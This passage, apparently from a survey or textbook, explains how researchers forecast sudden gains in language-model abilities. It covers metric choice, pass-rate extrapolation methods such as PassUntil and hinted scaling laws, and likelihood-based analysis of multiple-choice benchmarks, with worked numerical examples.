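The power law lets the loss shrink towards zero, so every task eventually reaches 100%. Real losses may level off above zero, for example because some reference answers are wrong or because the model cannot tell whether to write "1,234" or "1234". If each token has a minimum loss *b*, the formula becomes

exact match = exp(−*L*(*b* + (*N*/*c*)^(−*a*)))

and the score can never exceed exp(−*Lb*), however large the model. With a minimum loss of 0.05 nats per token, a model can reach 95% on one-token answers, 61% on ten-token answers and 8% on fifty-token answers.

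A minimum loss also changes the forecast well before the score reaches its ceiling. With ten-token answers, *a* = 0.3 and a minimum loss of 0.05 nats, going from 1% to 50% takes a model about 27,000 times larger, compared with 550 times larger when there is no minimum. With a minimum of 0.07 nats, the score never reaches 50%. When exact match is 1%, the total loss per token is 0.46 nats, so a forecaster would have to detect that 0.07-nat minimum when it makes up only about a seventh of the loss.

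This ceiling applies to sampling at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, a model can score 100% with a loss well above zero if the correct token is always the most likely one. The forecaster therefore needs to know the decoding method as well as the loss.

### The size at which the score rises

Schaeffer and colleagues started from tasks whose jumps other researchers had already reported and showed that a different metric gave a smoother curve. They suggested that smooth metrics are probably better for forecasting, but they did not fit a curve to small models and predict the size at which a larger model's exact-match score would rise. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt gain or when, so in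 that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

Some critics added that anyone can straighten a rising curve after seeing it by choosing a suitable scale, so the test is whether someone can choose the scale in advance. Defenders replied that edit distance and the Brier score are ordinary ways of giving partial credit. They proposed checking whether both continue to show gradual progress on new benchmarks and new models, which would mean the choice was not just a fit to old data. Even then, a steady curve in edit distance is useful as a warning only if someone can use it to predict when exact-match accuracy will rise.

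Schaeffer and colleagues were more cautious than their paper's title. They wrote that some abilities previously claimed to be emergent appear to be products of the analysis, but that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. They could not query several model families with claimed jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla.

### Whether the whole answer matters

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and Wei saw little use in giving a model partial credit for 37. By contrast, Sanmi Koyejo, the 2023 paper's senior author, argued in Quanta Magazine that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. Miranda pointed out that school exams often give credit to a pupil who forgets to carry a one.

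They are partly arguing about different things. If a user needs a correct total, the score that matters jumps, and a nearly correct model isn't useful under any metric. But a forecaster can use a smooth metric that nobody cares about in itself, as long as it predicts one that people do care about. Wei accepted this and said that such a metric would be very significant, but he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, and he regarded the question as open.

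Exact match is harder to calculate from partial credit than the formula suggests, because mistakes on different tokens are not independent. Suppose two models each average one wrong digit per five-digit answer. The first gets 80% of answers completely right and every digit wrong in the rest, while the second gets exactly one digit wrong every time. Their average edit distances are the same, but their exact-match scores are 80% and 0%. Treating the digits as independent gives 33% for both.

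Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the independence assumption is false, but defended it as an approximation that reproduced the general shape of the published curves. The approximation is good enough to explain why a curve might look sudden, but not to predict a score. Calculating the log-likelihood of the answer to a single question doesn't require this assumption, but a forecaster still has to combine questions of different difficulty.

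### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

Wei also replied that some jumps remain after a change of metric. On three BIG-bench tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues had tried the benchmark's partial-credit metrics, and the scores still rose sharply at the same model size. Schaeffer and colleagues answer in their appendix that partial credit does not always make a metric smooth. One of the metrics, BLEU, compares sequences of one to four words in the output and the reference. A three-word output identical to its reference scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, a metric based on the longest shared sequence of words, changed sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

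This does not explain the bends in the loss described earlier. Wei's example was transcribing text into or out of the International Phonetic Alphabet. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature still shows discontinuities with one-step predictions and continuous metrics. Wei also cited tasks on which performance worsens over several model sizes and then rises steeply, and doubted that a different metric would make those curves predictable.

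Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for other causes of sudden gains. One is a break in the scaling law. Another is a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that language consists of many discrete subtasks and that larger networks learn more of them. A task that needs several of these subtasks would become possible only once a network had learned them all. Either account could hold for some abilities while scoring explains others.

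Later work mostly takes this mixed position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but that sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics and within single training runs. For instance, Zhao and colleagues found that the split between lucky and unlucky random seeds remained when they replaced exact match with the highest loss on any answer token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the metric as the first thing to check before claiming emergence, followed by the prompt, the mix of easy and hard questions, and measures of progress inside the model.

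### Tasks with an unknown number of steps

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compared the metric argument to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from near zero to near one over a short period. A coach who tracks the jump height and knows the hurdle's height can forecast when this will happen.

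On many real tasks, nobody knows how good a model must be to succeed. A model must get many steps right to complete a long piece of reasoning, and Barak argued that people often cannot break such a task into predictable parts before they have solved it. So even an exact forecast of a model's loss may not be enough to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the training compute cannot.

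Suppose a forecaster knows that a future model will get each step right 90% of the time. The model will solve a ten-step task about 35% of the time and a fifty-step task about 0.5% of the time. Miscounting the steps matters as much as getting the exponent wrong did for GPT-3's sums. Researchers who later forecast code and maths scores used sampled pass rates, which do not require counting the steps.

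## Forecasting code and maths scores from smaller models

Small models almost never succeed at hard tasks, so their pass rates are difficult to measure by sampling. Since 2023, several groups have sampled each question many times to estimate these tiny pass rates, then extrapolated the trend to larger models. Some also used the likelihood of a reference answer when no sample succeeded.

### The GPT-4 forecast

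The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In each problem, the model writes a function from a short description, and a program tests the code. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began.

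The forecast used a power law in training compute, *C*:

−(average of ln pass rate) = α *C*^(−*k*)

The average is over problems, and α and *k* are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the same curve for exact match, but with model size instead of compute and a calculated probability instead of a measured pass rate.

Averaging log pass rates, like averaging log-likelihoods, can imply a much lower score than the benchmark's usual one unless the problems are about equally hard. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. On the third-easiest group, the only one it plotted, GPT-4's result was almost exactly on the fitted curve. OpenAI reported that the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

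The method can't handle the hardest problems, which matter most for predicting sudden gains. The logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined, so every model in the fit has to solve every problem at least once within a large sampling budget. OpenAI hypothesized that the law held for all the problems but could not check this where small models never succeeded. Scores on HumanEval as a whole were also well above zero by then, since GPT-3.5 solved 48% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 67%.

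Outsiders cannot check the forecast either, because OpenAI did not publish the fitted constants, the number of samples per problem, or GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method. The constants matter a great deal when extrapolating this far. If the true pass rate is 50% at 1,000 times the compute of the largest fitted model, an error of 0.02 in *k* moves the forecast to about 45% or 55%.

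OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. That loss, too, was close to the predicted curve, but it is an average over general code and does not give a score on any benchmark.

OpenAI gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. In this task, the model judges whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and regardless of how the bet turned out. Accuracy fell as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI plotted only accuracy for this task, so its results do not show whether the likelihood of the right answer had started to recover before accuracy did.

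### Sampling until a success

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, aimed to make the same kind of forecast openly, with models they trained themselves. Their method, PassUntil, samples and checks answers to a question one at a time until *r* have passed. If that takes *K* samples, the estimated pass rate is *r*/*K*. Easy questions need few samples, so most of the computation goes to hard ones.

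Hu and colleagues set *r* to 1 or 2. If a model had not succeeded *r* times, they stopped after 100,000 samples on most tasks and after 10,000 on HumanEval. A model with a true pass rate of one in 100,000 would succeed at least once in 100,000 samples about 63% of the time.

With so few successes, *r*/*K* is noisy and tends to be too high, because a lucky early success produces a very large estimate. At a true pass rate of one in 1,000, the estimate averages about seven in 1,000 when *r* is 1 and two in 1,000 when *r* is 2. Averaging over many questions does not remove this bias. It may not have affected the HumanEval results much. The pass rates that Hu and colleagues list for individual HumanEval problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that they drew a fixed number of samples per problem, and that method gives unbiased estimates.

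The next step is to fit a curve. Hu and colleagues used much the same formula as the GPT-3 arithmetic paper but folded the answer length into the constant *c*, so a model with *N* parameters has a pass rate of exp(−*c N*^(−*a*)). Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

ln(−ln pass rate) = ln *c* − *a* ln *N*

A forecaster plots the left side of the equation against ln *N* for the small models, draws a line through the points and extends it to predict the value for a larger model. The derivation assumes that one correct answer is much more likely than the others, that a good enough model could reach zero loss, and that the loss falls at the same rate on every token.

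Hu and colleagues forecast pass rates in two ways. The simpler one fits a single line to the average pass rate over all questions. The other fits a separate line to each question and averages the forecasts. They preferred separate lines because easy questions reach their ceiling while hard ones are still near zero. On one easy HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% in their smallest model to 80% in the model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a hard one, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three passed 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time. A line through those three points gives about 1.6% for a model with 2.4 billion parameters. In an average over both problems, the easy one would hide that growth almost entirely.

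For questions with too few successes to fit a line, Hu and colleagues used the loss on the reference answer, which they could measure on a model of any size. They fitted a relationship between loss and pass rate on the easier questions, where they had both. They then extrapolated the loss on each hard question to the larger model and converted it into a pass rate. The slope of the fitted relationship was 0.22 and 0.23 on HumanEval for two differently trained series of models, but 0.43 on guessing films from emoji and 0.96 on questions about dates. The conversion therefore carried over between series of models on the same task, but it has to be measured again for each new task.

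This need for measurement was also Hu and colleagues' main reason for not using loss alone. They pointed out that a loss of 1.0 does not directly imply an accuracy of 0.2. Two questions with the same loss can have different pass rates, because one may have many correct solutions besides the reference. Even a single correct string can have several probabilities, because a model may be able to produce it as different sequences of tokens. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can represent "123" as one token or as two or three shorter ones. Hu and colleagues therefore treated loss as a way to save computation, which would be unnecessary if they could draw enough samples to see every question solved.

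### The 2.4-billion-parameter test

To test the method, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with seven sizes each, from about 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters. One series was trained only on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text, with about 20 training tokens per parameter for each model. The researchers fitted the curves to the six smaller sizes and compared the forecast for the largest with its measured pass rate.

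Besides HumanEval, they used two BIG-bench tasks, Emoji Movie and Date Understanding. Emoji Movie involves guessing films, and other researchers had reported a sudden gain on it. Date Understanding involves reasoning about calendar dates. They sampled 50 questions from each task, then removed nine from Emoji Movie and three from Date Understanding. The answers to those nine were films whose titles are common words such as "it", which even a tiny model can produce by accident. Removing them is reasonable because the pass rate on these questions hardly changed with model size, but forecasters who keep them will get different curves at very low pass rates.

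| Task | Models | Measured pass rate | Forecast, one line for the whole test | Forecast, one line per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | code only | 5.990% | 6.550% (9% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval | code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% (21% too high) | 4.402% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding | code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie | code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

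The 0.05% error quoted in the paper's abstract is the lowest of the eight entries. Part of that accuracy must be luck, because at 1,600 samples per problem, chance alone could move the measured HumanEval score by up to about 0.8% of its value, many times the reported error. Fitting each question separately cut the average error from about 12% to 6%, but made the Emoji Movie forecast worse.

The forecasts also covered only a small increase in compute. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one down and trained on 1.6 times as many tokens, so it used about 2.5 times the compute, whereas OpenAI had claimed a factor of 1,000. Over a 2.5-fold increase, even a poorly estimated exponent has little effect on the forecast. An error of 0.02 in the exponent would shift a 50% forecast by about half a point here, compared with five points over a 1,000-fold increase.

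Every measured score was 6% or lower, so none of these tasks had yet shown a sudden gain. The experiment does show that models improve fairly regularly even while their scores are near zero. If asked each of the 41 Emoji Movie questions once, the largest model would get them all wrong about nine times out of ten, so an ordinary evaluation would usually score it zero, like all the smaller models, whereas PassUntil could rank them. The experiment did not test whether the same line would have continued to 50%, and Hu and colleagues listed the lack of models with 10 billion or more parameters as a limitation. They also restricted the method to tasks on which random guessing scores zero, which rules out multiple-choice tests.

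### Accelerated emergence

Hu and colleagues found that the line curved on another set of tasks, eight from BIG-bench called Unnatural In-context Learning. In each task, the model has to infer an odd rule from four solved examples in the prompt. One task is to rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, another is to copy a list of letters, and another is to reverse one. Each task had 20 questions.

For five of the eight tasks, the plot of ln(−ln pass rate) against ln *N* curved downward, so the pass rate rose faster with model size than a straight line would predict. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models failed in all 100,000 samples, leaving too few points to judge the shape.

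An ordinary plot of scores can't distinguish a downward bend on the log-log plot from steady growth, because a straight line on the log-log plot also looks like a sudden rise when plotted as a pass rate. But a downward bend, like the bends in loss described earlier, makes a forecast from small models overestimate the size at which the gain occurs, so the warning comes late or not at all.

Some researchers had suggested that tasks jump because they require several reasoning steps. Hu and colleagues proved that, under their law, several steps bend the line the other way. Suppose that the success rate of each step *i* follows the law with its own constants. The chance of getting every step right is the product of the individual chances, so the exponents add:

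−ln(pass rate) = *c*₁*N*^(−*a*₁) + *c*₂*N*^(−*a*₂) + …

As models grow, the steps that improve quickly stop contributing to the sum, and the slowest to improve dominates it. Progress therefore slows relative to the line unless all the steps improve at the same rate.

For example, suppose a task has two steps, one with *c*₁ = 8 and *a*₁ = 1 and the other with *c*₂ = 2 and *a*₂ = 0.1. The pass rate is 0.005% at size 1 and 9% at size 10. Extending the line through those two points gives 57% at size 100, but the true rate is 26%, so a forecaster would predict the gain much too early. The score still rises steeply from near zero, so the theorem is consistent with the earlier explanation that long answers cause jumps. It shows only that, under the assumed law for each step, having multiple steps does not cause acceleration.

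Hu and colleagues suggested instead that a network may contain several circuits, parts of the network that each carry out a particular computation, and that any one of them can solve the task. If each circuit's success rate follows the law and the best circuit determines the result, then

ln(−ln pass rate) = the smallest of (ln *c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ ln *N*)

The minimum of several straight lines either bends downward or stays straight. Suppose that one circuit has *c* = 6 and *a* = 0.2, and another has *c* = 60 and *a* = 1. The first is better in small models, with a pass rate of 0.25% at size 1 and 2.3% at size 10. Extending its line gives 9% at size 100, but the second circuit overtakes it at about size 18 and reaches 55% at size 100. Pass rates below size 10 would not reveal the second circuit, because it contributes much less than the first at those sizes.

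The evidence for this explanation is weak. Hu and colleagues fitted a smoothed version with two circuits, and it followed the measured curves better than a straight line did. But it has four constants instead of two, and there were at most seven points to fit, so some improvement was certain. They described their test as superficial, and they fitted the curves to existing scores without forecasting any of the eight tasks.

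Averaging could also produce the bend. If some of the 20 questions improve slowly and others start lower but improve quickly, the average pass rate rises faster once the second group contributes most of it, even though each question follows a straight line. Hu and colleagues fitted only the average on these tasks, reasoning that each task tests one skill and its questions probably vary little in difficulty. Fitting a separate line to each question would have tested that assumption.

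### Many attempts and reference solutions

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2025), by the three researchers behind the GPT-3 arithmetic paper and Noam Levi, compared forecasts based on compute with forecasts based on reference-answer likelihood. It tested Pythia, a public family of models with many training checkpoints. The tests used eight model sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with up to eight checkpoints each, and together covered about five orders of magnitude of compute.

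The models answered 128 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, and 128 from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast pass-at-*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. For a problem with pass rate *p*,

pass-at-*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

so a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a pass-at-1,000 of 63%. A large *k* lifts weak models off the floor in much the same way as PassUntil does. To estimate it from *n* samples of which *s* passed, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain at least one success, then averaged over the problems.

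They fitted three laws for −ln(pass-at-*k*). One depends on training compute *C* and another on the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

−ln(pass-at-*k*) = *E* + *A*/*C*^α

−ln(pass-at-*k*) = *E*′ + *B*/*N*^β + *G*/*D*^γ

The remaining law replaces resources with likelihood. Benchmarks such as GSM8K come with a worked solution to each problem, and the law uses the probability *Q* that the model gives to these solutions:

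−ln(pass-at-*k*) = ξ + *H*(−ln *Q*)^κ

All the other letters are constants fitted separately for each *k*. Schaeffer and colleagues describe *Q* as an average log-likelihood, but their formula averages the probabilities, which can give a very different value.

To test the forecasts, Schaeffer and colleagues withheld the result of the model trained with the most compute, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens. They fitted each law to checkpoints below a compute limit, predicted the withheld result, and repeated this with higher limits. The test covered a single family of models, and the result they predicted was already known.

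On GSM8K, the compute law needed at least one checkpoint within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute when *k* was 1 or 100, and within a factor of about 30 when *k* was 10,000. With such a checkpoint, its error levelled off at roughly 10% for the smaller values of *k*. That error applies to −ln(pass-at-*k*), so a 10% error gives a forecast between 8% and 13% when the true rate is 10%, and between 0.6% and 1.6% when it is 1%. At *k* = 10,000 the relative error was larger, though still below 100%. Even a 100% error has little effect when scores are near the ceiling, because it gives a forecast of 98% for a true rate of 99%.

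The three laws predicted the target about equally well, with the likelihood law slightly better for small *k* and slightly worse for large *k*, but the likelihood law's constants were far more stable. On GSM8K, Schaeffer and colleagues got nearly the same constants for it from models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target, while the other laws' constants settled only when the models were within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the target's compute. The relationship between the likelihood of a worked solution and the pass rate seems to stay the same as these models improve, which is useful for forecasting.

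That stability is of limited use for advance warning, because the law contains no term for compute. To forecast the pass rate of a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster must first predict its reference likelihood, and any error in that prediction carries over to the pass rate. The law is better suited to a model in training, where a developer can measure the likelihood at each checkpoint with little compute and convert it into an estimated pass rate without drawing thousands of samples.

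The advantage also disappeared on MATH, where the exponent of the likelihood law was stable over two orders of magnitude and that of the compute law over three. Schaeffer and colleagues did not know why this happened, or why the probability of one particular worked solution should track the pass rate so closely when a problem may have very many valid solutions. They also left open whether the relationship would hold if developers trained models heavily towards the benchmark.

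Extrapolating these curves is risky because a good fit to weak models can imply a ceiling that does not exist. At the smallest *k* on GSM8K, the compute law had a constant term of *E* ≈ 2, which implies that no amount of compute could raise the score above about 14%. The law based on parameters and tokens, fitted to the same data, put the ceiling at about 2%. Other models, trained differently, have easily passed both figures. OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-4, which had seen part of GSM8K's training set and wrote out its reasoning.

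Forecasts also depend on how developers divide compute between parameters and tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the parameters-and-tokens law reduces to the compute law when a developer always chooses the best division, with exponents linked by 1/α = 1/β + 1/γ. If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.6, α is 0.2. If the developer instead keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, the compute exponent at large scale is half the smaller of β and γ, or 0.15. A forecast that assumes the wrong training recipe can therefore be off even when the fit is good.

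### Direct forecasts from compute

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) argued for leaving likelihood out altogether. They fitted −ln(accuracy) = *A*/*C*^α directly to benchmark scores, where *C* is compute. The usual method first uses compute to predict a proxy, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and then uses the proxy to predict accuracy. They found that the errors of the two stages compound. For code, it is also unclear which proxy to use, since a problem can have more than one correct answer.

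They trained their own models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. The average error was 5.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 1.7 on HumanEval and 1.5 on LBPP, another programming benchmark. Across twelve benchmarks it was about two points. The ratio of absolute to relative errors implies that the held-out models scored roughly 58% on GSM8K, 33% on HumanEval and 11% on LBPP. These forecasts therefore concern abilities that the models had clearly acquired, unlike the forecasts for the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

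However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method can therefore forecast how far a score will climb once it has started climbing, but not when the climb will start. Their comparison does not settle whether reference likelihood helps with the runs they left out, where it would be most useful.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that no simple formula covers every task, since some scores rise steadily with scale, others level off and some fall. They also argue that averaging the loss over all tokens hides useful information. They trained a neural network to extend accuracy curves using past scores and the losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. Because the method learns from past scores, it still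 needs scores that have begun to change.

### Hints for models that score zero

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with the floor by making the test easier. They give a model part of a worked solution and vary how much it receives, so that even small models solve some problems. One version shows the opening of the solution, and another shows all of it with some of the words hidden. A third adds the scores that a stronger model assigns to each possible next token, with a weight *H*, to the small model's own scores before sampling. At *H* = 0 the test is the original one.

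Accuracy rose smoothly both with the amount of help and with training compute, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fitted one S-shaped surface to all the results:

accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃))

Here *C* is the logarithm of compute, σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), *A* and *L* are the upper and lower levels, and *F* is the lowest possible score. The slope comes from the small models' scores with hints, and setting *H* to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

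They tested this on Delphi, a family of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations. On GSM8K without hints, scores stayed at the floor until about 10²² operations, and the largest model reached 25.9%. A surface fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, predicted that score to within three points. This surface used the version with a stronger model, which had the solution in its prompt. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, or 12 points too low when it included models up to 10²² operations. When fitted to only the three smallest models, it gave a prediction that was too high.

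Of the experiments on code and maths, this one comes closest to advance warning of a sudden gain, since the forecast uses models well below the size at which the score starts to rise. Like forecasts from reference likelihood, it uses a solution that small models cannot yet write, but it is based on task success throughout and needs no conversion from loss. It is still a retrodiction, because the large Delphi models already existed and van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of the surface after seeing how accuracy varied across the whole family.

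Van Adrichem and colleagues also applied hints that need only a reference solution to released model families on harder tests, including recent papers of the AIME mathematics competition. Over all the families and benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. They moved combinations in which every model scored zero without hints from the main results to an appendix, because they considered prediction trivial there. To a forecaster who sees only the small models, however, a test that will stay at zero looks the same as one that is about to jump, so a method that infers progress from hinted scores could raise a false alarm on these combinations.

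## Multiple-choice tests and the wrong answers

Sampling until the model succeeds does not help forecasters on multiple-choice tests, because random guesses are often right. But these tests list every permitted answer, so an evaluator can compute the model's probability for each one without sampling. The score then depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

### Scoring by likelihood

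Evaluators put multiple-choice questions to a language model in two ways. In ranked classification, they feed the model the question followed by the text of each option in turn, and count the most likely option as the model's answer. In the letter format, they list all the options in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, note that ranked classification measures progress across a wide range of model sizes, whereas models cannot handle the letter format until they have several billion parameters. Accuracy on the same questions can therefore rise gradually with model size in ranked classification but stay flat in the letter format until models are large enough to handle it.

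Options in ranked classification usually differ in length, and longer ones tend to have a lower total likelihood. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, characters or bytes, which can change the model's answer. Suppose the right option has 20 characters and a log-likelihood of −10 nats, and a wrong one has 10 characters and a log-likelihood of −6 nats. The wrong option has the higher total, but dividing by characters puts the right one ahead, at −0.5 against −0.6.

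### From likelihood to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a likelihood turns into a score, one question at a time. The calculation starts from the log-likelihood of the right option. Raising *e* to that power gives its probability, which may be tiny because the model spreads its probability over every possible continuation. Dividing by the total for the listed options gives the right option's share:

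share = P(right) / (P(option 1) + P(option 2) + … + P(option *k*))

The evaluator then turns the shares into a score. Accuracy on a question is 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. The Brier score adds up a squared error for every option:

Brier score = (1 − share of the right option)² + sum of (share of each wrong option)²

The Brier score for multiple options is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for complete confidence in one wrong option. With two options, it is twice the simpler version described earlier. The wrong options first affect the calculation when each option's probability is converted to a share of the total, so both final scores depend on them.

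To find the step at which scores stop following scale, Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of public models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, treating the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, separately. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute across the models in a family, and they repeated this at every step in calculating the score. A correlation of 1 means that the score rose consistently with compute, and 0 means that the two were unrelated.

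On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-likelihood of the right option had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of questions, regardless of model family. The right option's share of the probability had a correlation that high on only about 40% of questions. Converting shares into Brier scores made little difference, and converting them into accuracy lowered the correlations further.

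The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues summarized each set of correlations in four ways, including the mean and the median, and checked whether the quantities followed the expected order, from log-likelihood, which should track compute most closely, to accuracy, which should track it least closely. The order held at least 82.4% of the time with Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line. It held 85.6% and 90.4% of the time with Spearman and Kendall correlations, which use only the rank order of the points.

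In the 2023 paper on GPT-3 arithmetic, switching to the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks. The score changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, but its use to a forecaster is limited because those include the probabilities of the wrong options, which may not change smoothly with compute.

Correlation with compute is an imperfect measure of predictability, particularly for accuracy. Suppose a model has eight checkpoints and gets a question right only at the last one. Its score never falls as compute increases, yet the rank correlation is only 0.58. A question that every checkpoint gets right has no defined correlation, although its score is easy to forecast. Part of the fall at the accuracy step therefore comes from scoring each question 0 or 1. This scoring cannot explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because the share can take any value between 0 and 1.

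Most of these families also vary the length of training, not the size of the model. In the analysis, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360 each consist of checkpoints from a single seven-billion-parameter model, and INCITE's six checkpoints cover only a fourfold range of compute. Schaeffer and colleagues did not hide the larger models' results and try to predict them, so the study did not measure how early token likelihood could warn of a gain. They left forecasting changes well in advance to future work.

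### A right answer that becomes wrong

Suppose a question has two options, and the right option's probability doubles between a smaller and a larger model while the wrong option's triples. The right option's probability has then risen in absolute terms but fallen relative to the wrong option's.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.015 | 0.045 |
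| Log-likelihood of the right option (nats) | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Share of the right option | 57% | 47% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

In the larger model, the right option's log-likelihood has risen by 0.69 nats, but the wrong option's has risen by 1.10 and overtaken it. An evaluator who recorded only the right option's likelihood would see progress on a question that the larger model now gets wrong.

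Even the right option's share of the probability does not always determine whether the model answers correctly. With four options, a share above 50% guarantees a right answer because no other option can match it, and a share below 25% guarantees a wrong one because at least one other option must be above 25%. Between those values, the result depends on how the rest is divided. If the right option has 40%, the model is right when the other three have 20% each but wrong when one of them has all of the remaining 60%.

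Averaging over many questions does not necessarily remove the problem. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the model's answer only if one of them is probable enough to compete with the right option, so the effects on different questions need not cancel out. The average probability of wrong options across a benchmark is therefore of little use for predicting which questions the model will get right.

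### Wrong options that gain likelihood too

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* tested OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. As the models grew, both the right and wrong options became more likely, and so did text made entirely of random tokens. The paper's explanation is that larger models are better at predicting more of the kind of text they have been given, even if it is noise.

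The smaller LaMDA models assigned similar average log-probabilities to right and wrong options on the three multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues plotted. The two averages separated only at slightly more than 10²² operations of training compute, where accuracy also rose substantially.

The average log-likelihoods of the right and wrong options can both rise with model size, even though the options' probabilities must add up to 1. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models give less extreme probabilities, so the averages include fewer very large negative logarithms. For example, two models might know nothing about a two-option test. The small one picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 0.99. It picks the right option half the time, so the average log-likelihood is about −2.3 nats for right and wrong options alike. The large one gives each option 0.5, for an average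 of about −0.7 nats. The right option's average is 1.6 nats higher in the large model, yet neither model can do better than chance.

The Brier score has the same weakness, improving from 0.98 to 0.5 in this example. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* shows this with four-option tests such as MMLU, on which A, B, C and D are right equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the same letter averages 1.5, and one that gives each letter 25% averages 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, even though it has learned nothing about how the questions relate to their answers.

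A gap between the likelihoods of the right and wrong answers is a better sign of ability than a rise in either, but Wei and colleagues' plot does not show that the gap opens before accuracy improves. The LaMDA models around the scale where it opens used about 7 × 10²¹, 2 × 10²² and 10²³ training operations. Neighbouring models therefore differ by factors of about three and five, and a lead smaller than that would not appear in the plot.

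*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* examined checkpoints and found that the six BIG-bench tasks with sudden gains across finished models improved smoothly during training. It attributes the gains to a widening gap in perplexity between right and wrong options. But on the 12 tasks that improved gradually, the average gap was slow to widen. Accuracy rose throughout, while the perplexities of right and wrong options fell together and separated only near the end. An average can hide individual questions on which the right option has already become more likely than the wrong ones.

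### The margin over the strongest wrong option

For each question, a forecaster therefore needs the log-likelihood of the right option minus that of the most likely wrong one, the same kind of margin as for one-token answers. In the two-option example, this margin fell from +0.29 to −0.12 nats.

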